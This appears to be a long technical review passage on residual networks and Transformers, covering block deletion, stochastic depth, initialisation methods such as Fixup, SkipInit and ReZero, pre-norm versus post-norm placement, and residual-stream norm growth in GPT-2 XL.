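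Refinement describes the later blocks of a stage better than the early ones that first build the representation. In the two designs whose first few blocks changed the stream the most, deleting the first block was catastrophic, while most later blocks could be deleted individually with minimal effect. No single deletion had a drastic effect in the 110-layer or wide ResNets.

The refinement and path interpretations both predict that deleting a block should do little harm. The refinement interpretation makes a clearer prediction about reordering, because blocks that improve the same estimate should be partly interchangeable within a stage. The path interpretation does not explain why the new paths created by reordering should work, and one NIPS reviewer thought the reordering results gave too little support for calling the network an ensemble.

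### Reusing one block's weights

If the later blocks all perform much the same refinement, they should be able to share weights. The path reading gives no reason to expect this. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, pointed out that a ResNet with the same weights in every block is a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps. Their networks with shared weights kept most of the accuracy of the unshared ones on CIFAR-10, but they were shallow, with about ten steps, and needed separate normalisation statistics for each step.

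Jastrzębski and colleagues shared one set of weights among the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage of the 110-layer network. Training and validation accuracy both got worse. Before training, repeatedly applying the same operation made the activations and gradients explode. Giving each repetition its own batch normalisation, with a small initial scale, largely fixed the problem.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
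|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, unshared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 110 layers, unshared | 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

Sharing weights therefore worked only partly. The extra repetitions helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, and separate weights worked better on both.

They also applied the last block of a trained network 20 more times. This made the activations explode, so they scaled down the block's output. With scaling, the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss rose. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, whose predictions would flip with a change of less than 10% in probability. There were only 51 such images on average, so the gain amounts to about five images.

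### Training with blocks missing at random

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, deleted blocks during training. For each batch of images, they switched off a random set of branches and left only the shortcuts. Block l of L stayed active with probability

p(l) = 1 − l/(2L),

so the first block was almost always present and the last was present half the time. On average, about 40 of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer network were active. At test time all the blocks ran, with each branch's output multiplied by its p(l) to match its average contribution during training.

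| Network | Dataset | Ordinary training | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 6.41% | 5.25% |
| 1,202 layers | CIFAR-10 | 6.67% | 4.91% |
| 152 layers | ImageNet | 21.78% | 21.98% |

Stochastic depth also cut training time by about 25% for a given number of passes through the data. With ordinary training, the 1,202-layer network was less accurate than the 110-layer one, as He and colleagues had found in 2015, but with stochastic depth it was more accurate. That fits their suggestion that the deeper network had overfitted, since dropping blocks acts as a regulariser. Huang and colleagues also measured larger gradients in the first layer of the first block, so easier optimisation may have contributed too. On ImageNet, stochastic depth did not improve accuracy, even after 120 passes.

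These results show that a network can learn while identity shortcuts randomly replace its blocks, but not that an ordinary network would tolerate having its blocks replaced this way. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more robust than an ordinary one, mainly at the blocks where the resolution changes.

Stochastic-depth training makes a much larger difference when many blocks are missing. Korol and colleagues tested 500 random choices of blocks to remove and found much higher average accuracy after stochastic-depth training. When they chose the blocks that mattered least individually, they could remove 20 of the 54 and lose 0.23 percentage points of accuracy. Greff and colleagues suggested that stochastic depth helps because random deletion penalises blocks for relying on one another.

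### Whether the paths form an ensemble

An ordinary ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained models, but the paths of a ResNet share weights and train together. Changing F₃, for example, alters the half of the paths that go through it. A NIPS reviewer of the paper by Veit and colleagues raised this point, and Dherin and Munn also call the analogy inexact for this reason. Another reviewer complained that the paper never defined "ensemble" and would accept only the weaker claim that ResNets behave like one. The published title makes that weaker claim, and Veit and colleagues thanked the reviewers for suggesting it.

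A third reviewer offered a simpler explanation, that removing one branch changes little because its output is small compared with the sum of all the branches' outputs. Dherin and Munn's expansion extends this argument to shuffling. The first-order term, Σ Fᵢ(x₀), is the same in any order, and deleting a block removes only one Fᵢ(x₀) from it. If the branches are small enough for that term to dominate, a ResNet should withstand both deletion and reordering, whether or not its paths make independent predictions. The reviewer added that the experiments could not rule out an "echo chamber", an ensemble whose members all vote the same way.

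*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports the idea that great depth is unnecessary. Its 14-layer network, with ten parallel branches in each block, reached 6.42% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% for the original 110-layer ResNet, which had about the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version with 23 parallel branches did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth still helped.

But the result does not show that the number of paths matters. If each branch has two layers, the 14-layer network has six blocks, each with ten branches and a shortcut. It therefore has 11⁶ (about 1.8 million) paths, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ in the 110-layer network.

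### Whether blocks specialise by input

In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how blocks work together by switching the branches of pretrained ImageNet networks on and off in every combination, producing 256 versions of an 18-layer ResNet with 8 blocks and 65,536 versions of a 34-layer one with 16. Averaging the outputs of all the versions gave the same top class as the full network for only 0.6% of images at 18 layers and 2.5% at 34, so a trained ResNet is not a plain average of its subnetworks.

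They then calculated interactions between blocks. For two blocks, the interaction is the output with both branches on, minus each output with only one on, plus the output with neither. It measures what the pair contributes beyond the sum of their separate effects. The same procedure works for larger groups, and adding all the terms recovers the full output exactly.

The squared size of the interactions was largest for groups of five blocks in the smaller network and ten in the larger. In the smaller network, groups of up to three blocks accounted for only about 14% of the total squared size. This is evidence against treating the branches as small, nearly independent corrections. However, large positive and negative terms can cancel, so the 14% is not a share of the final output.

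When Yan and colleagues scaled down every branch without retraining, smaller groups became dominant, as Dherin and Munn's expansion would predict, but the network's behaviour also changed. In the 18-layer network, the top class matched the original network's for 93.8% of images with branches at 95% of their normal size, 73.1% at 80%, and 5.2% at 50%. Approximations that assume small branches may work better for the 110-layer network, which spreads its changes over 54 blocks.

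The largest interactions also depended on the image. Images of the same class shared more of these interactions than images of different classes, and shuffling the class labels removed nearly all the difference. Yan and colleagues call this "implicit soft routing", although every block still runs for every image.

The size of the effect depended on the output examined. For the score of the predicted class, the overlap between images of the same class was up to 0.125 higher at 18 layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the scores of all 1,000 classes together, the difference was at most 0.036. Part of the larger figure may arise because images with the same predicted class use the same output score.

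Most of the important interactions were common to all images. The largest 13% or so for each image, measured using all the class scores, had an average overlap with the set for the whole dataset of 0.871 at 18 layers and 0.892 at 34. Harder images did not involve noticeably more interactions or larger groups of blocks, as no correlation with difficulty exceeded 0.088.

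## Where normalisation sits in ResNets and Transformers

Deleting one block from a trained ResNet usually does little harm. One simple explanation is that the block's output is small compared with the residual stream. Part of this difference in size is present before training and depends on where the network normalises its signal. In a Transformer, the placement of normalisation also determines whether the shortcut passes its input unchanged.

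### Variance at initialisation

Consider a residual branch whose weights are random with mean zero. Its output is uncorrelated with its input, so the two variances add:

Var(x + F(x)) = Var(x) + Var(F(x)).

Variance-preserving initialisation gives F(x) the same variance as x, so every block doubles the variance of the stream. After fifty blocks, the variance has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, and a typical entry of the vector is about 34 million times as large. The same starting weights would keep the variance steady in a plain network, which doesn't add each block's input to its output.

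If the branch first normalises its input to variance 1, its output also has a variance of about 1, however large the stream has become. A stream that enters the first block with variance 1 enters block ℓ with variance ℓ and leaves it with variance ℓ + 1. The branch supplies 1/(ℓ + 1) of the outgoing variance, which is half in the first block and about 2% in block 50.

*Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) uses this calculation to explain why batch normalisation makes very deep ResNets trainable. The normalisation divides the branch's input by √ℓ but does not change the shortcut, so most blocks in a deep network nearly copy their input at initialisation. The gradient through the branch shrinks by the same factor. Under the same assumptions, block ℓ multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1/ℓ, so fifty blocks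 together multiply it by 51 instead of 2⁵⁰.

In block 50, the branch's output has 2% of the variance of the stream it joins but is 1/√50, or about 14%, as long, because length grows with the square root of variance. After 50 blocks, the original input accounts for only 1/51 of the stream's variance. Late blocks therefore pass on their input nearly unchanged, but most of that input comes from earlier branches.

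Measurements on untrained networks matched the theory. In a linear network, the variance doubled at every block without normalisation and grew in proportion to depth with it. A convolutional ReLU network given CIFAR-10 images also showed linear growth, with a slope slightly below 1. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, the vectors for different images share a component, which batch normalisation subtracts. In a fully connected ReLU network, that component made up about 32% of the stream's mean square. Batch normalisation therefore divides by somewhat less than √ℓ, but the divisor still grows in proportion to √ℓ.

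### Training 1,000 layers with and without normalisation

If small branches make deep ResNets trainable, a network without normalisation should also train when its branches are made small in another way. De and Smith tested this with SkipInit, which removes the normalisation and multiplies each branch's output by a single learned number α. They trained ResNets of twice the standard width on CIFAR-10 and tuned the learning rate separately for each version. In the table, d is the number of residual blocks, roughly half the number of layers.

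| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation on the branch | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalisation, α = 1 | 93.0% | Failed | Failed |
| No normalisation, α = 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No normalisation, α = 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| No normalisation, sum divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | Failed |
| Normalised branch, sum divided by √2 | 93.5% | 94.6% | Failed |
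| Normalised branch and shortcut path | 93.5% | 94.5% | Failed |
| One normalisation, before the classifier | 93.0% | 94.1% | Failed |

When each residual branch is multiplied by α = 1/√d, where d is the number of residual blocks, each block multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/d. The variance therefore grows by a factor of less than e, about 2.7, across the whole network, whatever its depth. Starting at α = 0, so that each block initially outputs an exact copy of its input, worked equally well. Both versions came within half a percentage point of batch normalisation.

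Dividing the sum of shortcut and branch by √2 also stops the variance from growing, so the rows with √2 test whether exploding activations were the only problem. The branch and the shortcut still contribute equally, though, and each block multiplies the shortcut by about 0.71. Over the roughly 500 blocks of the 1,000-layer network, the direct path would pass on about 10⁻⁷⁵ of the input. At 100 layers it would pass on less than a ten-millionth, yet the version with normalised branches still reached 94.6%. As in the 2016 tests of altered shortcuts, the product of the factors along the direct path can be used to predict trouble at great depth, but not the exact depth at which it begins.

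The doubling is also consistent with an earlier result, in which Greff and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet without normalisation. That network has 16 blocks, so doubling would make a typical entry 256 times as large, which evidently did not prevent training. The 100-layer network that failed has about 48 blocks, so the same growth would make a typical entry about 17 million times as large.

De and Smith also ruled out weight shrinkage as the reason SkipInit worked. Their loss included a penalty on large weights, which dominated at the start of training in deep networks and shrank the weights quickly. When they removed the penalty, the 1,000-layer network still trained and reached 92.1%.

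They also argued that higher learning rates are not the main benefit of batch normalisation. With small batches, the best learning rates were similar with and without normalisation, and well below the highest stable ones, but the normalised networks were still more accurate. With large batches, the higher rates did matter. A 50-layer SkipInit network on ImageNet reached 74.9% accuracy with batches of 256 images, against 75.0% for batch normalisation. With batches of 4,096, it reached only 70.8%, against 74.9%. Making the residual branches small at initialisation therefore provides one benefit of batch normalisation, probably the most important one for training deep networks, but not all of them.

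Small branches would also explain why Veit and colleagues found that short paths carry most of the gradient, since the gradient along a path is multiplied by another small factor at every branch the path goes through.

### Other ways to start with small branches

One method keeps batch normalisation and changes only the starting value of its learned scale, γ. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) set γ to 0 in the last normalisation of every branch, so each block began by copying its input. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, this lowered top-1 error from 23.84% to 23.60% with batches of 256 and from 24.11% to 23.74% with batches of about 8,000. Their aim was speed, and they trained this network in an hour by dividing each batch among 256 processors. Their deepest ResNet had 101 layers.

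A branch whose γ starts at zero outputs zero but can still learn, because the gradient for γ depends on the normalised signal that γ multiplies, which is not zero. The first training step therefore moves γ away from zero, and the earlier weights in the branch then start to receive a gradient. At Li and colleagues' dead starting point, by contrast, every weight in the branch is zero.

*Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) removes normalisation altogether, using a method based on how far one training step moves the network's output. Suppose a branch has m layers and each layer multiplies by a single number, so that F(x) = a₁a₂…aₘx. Let P be the product of x and all the factors except aⱼ. A gradient step with learning rate η changes aⱼ by an amount proportional to ηP. This changes the output by P times that amount, which is proportional to ηP².

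The updates to different branches push the output in highly correlated directions, so L branches move it about L times as far as one branch does. To keep the total near η at any depth, P² has to be about 1/L. Fixup achieves this by setting the last layer of each branch to zero and multiplying the starting weights of its other layers by

L^(−1/(2m − 2)).

For two-layer branches this factor is 1/√L, or about 0.14 in a network with 54 blocks. Fixup also initialises the classifier's weights to zero. It gives each branch a learned multiplier that starts at 1 and a few scalar biases that start at 0.

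With Fixup, a 10,000-layer network matched the accuracy of batch normalisation after one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images. Zhang and colleagues stopped there because of the computation required, so the result is stronger evidence about early training than about final accuracy. On ImageNet, a 50-layer Fixup network fitted the training images better than a normalised one but had a higher test error, 27.6% against 23.6%. Training it on blends of pairs of images, a form of regularisation, reduced the error to 24.0%. When Fixup replaced layer normalisation in a translation Transformer, the German-to-English score rose from 34.2 to 34.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

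Zhang and colleagues, who introduced Fixup, considered scaling the other layers both necessary and sufficient for extreme depth. But De and Smith, who introduced SkipInit, trained 1,000-layer networks without it, and found that either the scaling or the zeroed last layer was enough on its own in pre-activation ResNets. Both steps make the branch small, which supports the broader explanation. With ImageNet batches of 4,096, Fixup reached 73.0% accuracy and SkipInit 70.8%, so the scaling may still help at high learning rates.

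In *ReZero is All You Need*, Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) independently proposed nearly the same formula as SkipInit, x + αF(x) with α starting at 0, and applied it to more kinds of network. Their example is a chain of L single-number layers with a shared weight w, which multiplies its input by (1 + αw)ᴸ. With w = 1 and 64 layers, the chain initially multiplies its input by 2⁶⁴ if α starts at 1, and leaves it unchanged if α starts at 0.

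| Method | Normalisation | What changes at the start | Deepest network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero final scale | Kept | Last γ in each branch set to 0 | 101 layers |
| Fixup | Removed | Last layer of each branch set to 0, other branch weights scaled down | 10,000 layers, for one pass |
| SkipInit | Removed | Branch multiplier set to 0 or 1/√d | 1,000 layers |
| ReZero | Removed, except in the convolutional ResNets | Branch multiplier set to 0 | 10,000 fully connected layers, 128 Transformer layers |

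The 10,000-layer ReZero network only had to fit the CIFAR-10 training images, so the Transformers provide a harder test. On a benchmark of Wikipedia text, ReZero Transformers reached 1.11 bits per byte with 64 layers and 1.08 with 128 (lower is better). A standard 64-layer Transformer diverged, as did a 64-layer ReZero version with α starting at 1.

In these models, the multipliers rose quickly at the start of training and then fell. By the end, the average absolute value of α was 0.090 with 12 layers and 0.019 with 64, close to one over the number of layers. Even when α started at 1 in a 12-layer model, it fell within about 50 steps and then followed much the same course. This suggests that training tends to produce small multipliers, at least in these models. The multipliers don't measure the branches' relative contributions, though, because the weights inside F can grow while α shrinks.

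Starting each block as an exact copy of its input does not guarantee better accuracy either. In Bachlechner and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, initialising the final scale at zero raised the error of a 110-layer ResNet from 6.24% to 7.49%, whereas adding the ReZero multiplier lowered it to 5.93%. The blocks in both networks initially compute the same thing, so the difference must arise during training.

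### Post-norm and pre-norm in Transformers

The original Transformer applied layer normalisation (LN) after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm. In pre-norm, the normalisation is inside the residual branch:

Post-norm: y = LN(x + F(x))

Pre-norm: y = x + F(LN(x))

A pre-norm Transformer also normalises the residual stream once at the end, before it predicts the next token. In 2016, Kaiming He and colleagues tested ResNets that normalised after the addition, much as post-norm Transformers do, and this made the networks less accurate.

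If x and F(x) are independent and each has variance 1, their sum has variance 2, so post-norm divides it by √2 and multiplies the shortcut's signal by about 0.71. The shortcut path passes on 1/64 of the input after the 12 sublayers of a six-layer Transformer, and about 4 parts in 10¹⁵ after 96 sublayers. The signal shrinks by the same factors in the ResNets whose sums were divided by √2, and De and Smith advised against normalising the shortcut path in Transformers for this reason.

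The assumption of equal variances makes post-norm look somewhat worse than it is. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, calculated the variances for a simplified Transformer at initialisation. Its feed-forward branch adds only half as much variance as the shortcut carries, because ReLU discards half the signal. The factor for that sublayer is therefore √(2/3), or about 0.82. Attention averages vectors from many positions, which can make its output smaller still. If attention added almost nothing, 48 layers would pass on about 6 parts in 100,000, which is still very little but far more than the 4 in 10¹⁵ calculated with equal variances.

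Post-norm shrinks the shortcut less when the branch outputs are small. If every branch's output were a tenth as long as the stream, each normalisation would multiply the shortcut by about 0.995, and 96 sublayers would pass on 62% of the input. Starting with small branches therefore protects the direct path in both pre-norm and post-norm networks. It is essential in very deep post-norm networks, because nothing else keeps the factor near 1.

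In a post-norm model, the normalisation after each sublayer removes each vector's mean and overall scale from the residual stream. Bachlechner and colleagues point out that this alone prevents the singular values of the network's Jacobian from all being near 1. In a pre-norm model, normalisation removes the mean and scale only from the branch's input, while the shortcut carries both forward.

### Gradients and learning-rate warm-up

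Post-norm Transformers usually need learning-rate warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises to its maximum over the first few thousand steps. Xiong and colleagues trained one to translate German into English. It scored about 34 BLEU with a warm-up of 4,000 steps and 8.45 without one. A warm-up of 500 steps gave 31.16 at one maximum learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate, so the length of the warm-up needed tuning. Training with plain gradient descent also needed warm-up, which suggests that the cause is not specific to Adam, the optimiser most people use for Transformers.

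Their explanation starts from the derivative of layer normalisation. Because the output always has the same scale, a small change to a long vector affects the output less than the same change to a short one. For a vector x with d entries, the largest singular value of the Jacobian is on the order of √d/‖x‖. In a pre-norm model with L layers, the length of the residual stream vector grows roughly as √L, so the final normalisation divides the gradient by about √L. In a post-norm model, the vectors entering each normalisation have the same length at any depth.

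The bounds on the gradient for the last feed-forward matrix reflect this difference:

Post-norm: of order d · √(ln d)

Pre-norm: of order d · √(ln d / L)

As Xiong and colleagues increased the model from 6 to 14 encoder and decoder layers, the gradient they measured stayed at about 1.6 with post-norm and shrank with pre-norm. Within a single post-norm model, the gradients were largest near the output and shrank towards the input, while in a pre-norm model they were about the same in every layer. A learning rate that suits the early layers of an untrained post-norm model is therefore too high for the last ones. After warm-up, the large gradients had become small. Training with a low, constant learning rate also worked, but much more slowly.

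If this explanation is right, a pre-norm model should not need warm-up. The pre-norm translation model also reached about 34 BLEU without warm-up, and its ninth checkpoint was nearly as good as the post-norm model's fifteenth. For BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, pre-norm sped up training by about 40%. The pre-norm version also trained at a learning rate three times as high, at which the post-norm version diverged.

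*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes later work that instead attributes the instability to amplification. In this account, post-norm models depend more heavily on their branches, so a given change to the weights shifts their output further. The variance arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose one training step changes each branch's output by an independent amount with variance ε², and each branch also passes on the relative disturbance it receives. A post-norm sublayer then adds ε²/2 to the relative variance of the disturbance, whereas pre-norm sublayer ℓ adds ε²/(ℓ + 1). Over 96 sublayers, the total is 48ε² with post-norm and about 4.2ε² with pre-norm.

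Both accounts imply that lower initial learning rates should help post-norm. They differ on whether correcting gradient sizes would be enough. The amplification account implies that it would not, because the output could still shift too far if the branches remained large.

### How GPT-2 scaled its weights with depth

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) used pre-norm for OpenAI's GPT-2. They moved the normalisation to the input of each sublayer, citing pre-activation ResNets, and added a final normalisation. They also made the branches smaller at the start of training by multiplying the initial weights of the residual layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of residual layers, to account for accumulation in the residual stream as depth increases.

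The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, or 96 sublayers, which gives a scaling factor of about 0.10 if each sublayer counts as one residual layer. If an unscaled branch adds a variance of 1, a scaled one adds 1/96, and all 96 together add 1. A stream that starts with variance 1 then ends with variance 2 instead of 97.

The scaling makes the most difference in the early sublayers. Without it, the relative contribution would fall from 1 in the first sublayer to 0.10 in the last. With it, every sublayer starts between 0.07 and 0.10. The scaling works because the last weight matrix in a GPT-2 branch comes after the normalisation. In the 2015 ResNet block, batch normalisation followed the last convolution and would have undone it.

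This sets only the starting point. In trained models, the norm of the residual stream usually grows by orders of magnitude from the first layers to the last.

### What each placement costs

Pre-norm gives the gradient an unscaled path back to the input. However, each branch reads a normalised copy of the stream, so a late sublayer receives a vector of standard size but has to change a stream that may be many times larger. *SiameseNorm* (2026) argues that this dilutes the late blocks' contributions and limits the network's effective depth. Post-norm returns the stream to a standard size after every addition, so each branch can keep a strong influence, but every gradient is multiplied by a long product of normalisation Jacobians.

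Researchers disagree about whether the growth of the pre-norm stream wastes late layers. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) obtained lower losses from a design whose stream grew even larger than in ordinary pre-norm.

Comparisons between pre-norm and post-norm depend heavily on model size and tuning. In Bachlechner and colleagues' test with 12 layers, post-norm diverged without warm-up. With only 100 warm-up steps, it reached the target of 1.2 bits per byte in 13,690 steps, compared with 17,765 for pre-norm. The pre-norm model learned faster at first, but the post-norm model overtook it. Xiong and colleagues found that pre-norm trained faster in translation, but this test shows that it does not always do so.

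*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) sampled hundreds of training configurations for models with 4 million to 134 million parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune throughout, and the study recommends pre-norm. It also cites a 2019 comparison in which post-norm did better at translation when training data was plentiful.

Srivastava and Kanan tuned the learning rate separately for each placement. They averaged the models' accuracy over seven benchmarks, with the following results.

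| Parameters | Pre-norm | Post-norm | Peri-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 40.8% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| 554 million | 46.0% | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 48.0% | Did not converge well | 51.6% |

At 554 million parameters, post-norm models collapsed at all but the lowest learning rates. The learning rates for the 1.3-billion-parameter models came from extrapolation, so a more careful search might find one at which post-norm works at that size. But a method that works only within such a narrow range is a serious risk when each training run is expensive.

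Depth caused problems for every placement in the table. In a separate experiment with narrow models, Srivastava and Kanan increased the number of layers from 48 to 512. Post-norm diverged at 192 layers and above, while pre-norm stopped improving after 256 and got worse at 512. DeepNet, a post-norm variant that enlarges the shortcut before each addition, improved at every depth. This agrees with the arithmetic, since a larger shortcut makes the branch relatively small and brings the factor of 0.71 close to 1. Chen and Wei's scaled shortcut relies on the same effect.

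The better placement can also depend on whether a model's blocks are trained together or added in stages. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) trained smaller models to imitate a larger one. When it trained all the blocks together, the two placements reached nearly the same validation loss, 2.7603 for pre-norm and 2.7607 for post-norm. When it added the blocks in stages, post-norm reached a lower loss than pre-norm, 2.7330 against 2.7658. Pre-norm was slightly better while the model had a single block, and post-norm was better once it had more. This may be because a post-norm model grown in stages never has to train a long stack of new layers at once.

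### Placement in the large models of 2025 and 2026

Pre-norm is the usual choice, but not a universal one. Chen and Wei call it the modern standard for large language models. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists GPT-3 and Google's PaLM among the models that established it, but notes that carefully tuned post-norm can end up slightly better. The 16 pretrained models from nine families that Srivastava and Kanan examined include pre-norm, post-norm and peri-norm designs.

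Peri-norm normalises both the input and the output of each branch:

y = x + LN(F(LN(x))).

Peri-norm keeps the identity shortcut. In pre-norm, the weights after the normalisation can grow during training and make a branch's output very large. In peri-norm, the second normalisation limits that output to a size set by its learned scale, so a branch can add a very large vector only if that scale is large. The stream can still grow. Peri-norm beat pre-norm at all three sizes in the table, but in the depth experiment its loss got worse beyond 96 layers.

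Other hybrids put some normalisation back on the shortcut path. HybridNorm combines pre-norm and post-norm throughout the network. Mix-LN uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones, so that the early layers can change the representation strongly while the later ones leave the shortcut unnormalised. If a quarter of 96 sublayers used post-norm, and the variances were equal, the direct path would pass on 1/4,096 of the input, compared with all of it under pre-norm and about 4 parts in 10¹⁵ if every sublayer used post-norm. Chen and Wei consider such hybrids more robust than pure post-norm and sometimes better than pre-norm, but expect the gradient problem to return at very large depths, because each remaining post-norm layer rescales the shortcut.

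## Measuring the residual stream in GPT-2 XL

At initialization, GPT-2's scaled weights make each sublayer's addition 7% to 10% as long as the residual stream, but training can change those proportions. In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured how the stream's length changes from layer to layer in the trained GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They used a way of describing Transformers that researchers at Anthropic had introduced in 2021.

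*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "residual stream" for vectors that others often called embeddings. Elhage and colleagues preferred the new name because it emphasises that layers add to a sum, and because a token's vector often carries information about other tokens too. They traced the design back through ResNets to highway networks and LSTMs.

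In their description, the stream does no computation of its own. Each layer reads from it by multiplying it by one matrix and writes to it by adding the output of a second matrix. An attention head often uses only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions (GPT-2 XL has 1,600), so different heads can write in separate directions without interfering. Whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. Space in the stream is still scarce, because a feed-forward sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

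Multiplying a late layer's reading matrix by an early layer's writing matrix gives a matrix that measures how strongly the late layer picks up what the early one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights. The calculation ignores normalisation, which divides everything in the stream by the stream's current length. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that trained models have special coordinates in the stream, although in theory individual coordinates should not matter, because rotating the stream and all the matrices attached to it changes nothing.

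### Why the length matters

GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so each branch reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard length. If the streams of two tokens point the same way but one is ten times as long, the branch produces the same output for both. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that this output affects the two streams very differently. A vector of length 10 added at a right angle turns a stream of length 10 by 45°, but a stream of length 100 by less than 6°.

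Normalisation removes the stream's length from the branch's input, so the branch cannot correct for differences in length between tokens. Its weights can at best suit the average length. As the stream grows, a late layer has to write longer vectors to have the same influence.

### Growth of 4.5% per layer

For *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), Heimersheim and Turner had GPT-4 write dozens of texts resembling GPT-2's training data and added a few of their own. They ran these through GPT-2 XL and recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer for every token position except the first.

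From layer 5 to layer 41, the length grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, or a factor of 4.9 over those 36 layers. The same rate over all 48 layers would give a factor of about 8.3, though growth was faster in the first few layers.

If the additions to the stream were independent and equal in size, as in an ordinary pre-norm network at initialisation, the stream's length would grow by a factor of just under 3 between layers 5 and 41, and the percentage growth would fall with depth. The steady exponential growth therefore seems to come from training. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 30 language models and also found that most token trajectories grew exponentially in the trained models but not in untrained ones.

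Heimersheim and Turner also looked at other GPT-2 models and at OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia models. In most of them, the residual stream grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grew faster than exponentially in the smallest models, including GPT-2 Small, and shrank near the last layers in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models.

In GPT-2 XL, the outputs of both kinds of sublayer also grew by about 4.5% per layer. The feed-forward outputs were longer vectors than the attention outputs and followed this trend closely, while the attention outputs fell below it from about layer 30. Over the middle of the network, both kinds of output therefore stayed roughly constant in size relative to the stream, whereas additions of equal size would have become steadily smaller relative to it.

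### What the growth rate leaves open

A growth rate does not by itself give the size of a layer's addition, because the result also depends on the angle between the addition and the stream. Let the stream have length 1 and let a layer add a vector of length r at an angle θ. The new length g satisfies

g² = 1 + 2r · cos θ + r².

Many combinations of length and angle are consistent with g = 1.045. The last column of the table gives the angle by which the addition turns the stream.

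| Length of the addition, relative to the stream | Angle to the stream | Turn in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0° | 0° |
| 10% | 66° | 5° |
| 20% | 83° | 11° |
| 30% | 90° | 17° |
| 50% | 99° | 28° |

A layer can lengthen the stream by 4.5% with an addition that points along the stream and has 4.5% of its length, or with one at a right angle that has about 30% of its length. The first leaves the stream's direction unchanged, and the second turns it by 17°. An addition about twice as long as the stream and pointing backwards would produce the same growth while reversing the stream's direction. The growth rate therefore establishes only that the lengths of a layer's attention and feed-forward outputs add up to at least 4.5% of the stream's length.

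In an appendix, Heimersheim and Turner calculated how long the stream would be after each sublayer if the addition were perpendicular to it and if the two were perfectly aligned. The measured length fell between these limits, and perpendicular additions would have produced far less growth than was observed. The additions therefore pointed partly along the stream, though Heimersheim and Turner did not measure the angle. Each addition was probably well under 30% of the stream's length.

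*Revisiting Residual Connections* (2025) gives the standard way to separate the two effects. It splits a branch's output f into a part parallel to the stream x and a part at right angles to it:

f = αx + f⊥, where α = ⟨x, f⟩ / ⟨x, x⟩.

Here ⟨x, f⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. After the addition, the stream is (1 + α)x + f⊥. Only f⊥ changes the stream's direction. The next normalisation removes the change in length, so the parallel part has no immediate effect on the next branch's input. It has a delayed effect, because every later addition is smaller relative to a longer stream.

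*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) found substantial parallel parts at all three layers it sampled in two Qwen3 models. Figliolia and Millidge's new design removes the parallel part and controls the length of each addition. The streams in their standard models grew up to 120 times as long as those in the redesigned ones.

### Which weights produce the growth

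Normalisation gives each branch an input of standard length, so the growth cannot compound by itself the way it does in a network without normalisation. Something else must make the later branches' outputs longer.

Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations for the longer outputs of later layers. Those layers could have larger weights, or some property of the stream could survive normalisation and lengthen the outputs. They illustrated the second explanation with the vectors ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and ½(−1, 1, 1, 1), which both have length 1. In their example, a layer detects two patterns. The first vector contains one of them and the second contains both. After a sigmoid, the outputs are about (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), with lengths of 1.12 and 1.41. (The study gives the first output as (1, 0), but the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5.) If the stream contained more features at later layers, the outputs could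 grow even if the weights did not.

To test this, they looked for growth that did not depend on the stream. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 attention heads, and each head has a matrix that determines its output for a given input. The typical size of these matrices grew at about the same rate as the actual attention outputs, but the absolute sizes matched poorly. Passing random inputs through all 25 matrices and summing the results gave a vector five times as long as the real output. This calculation left out the attention weights between tokens, and real streams are not random vectors.

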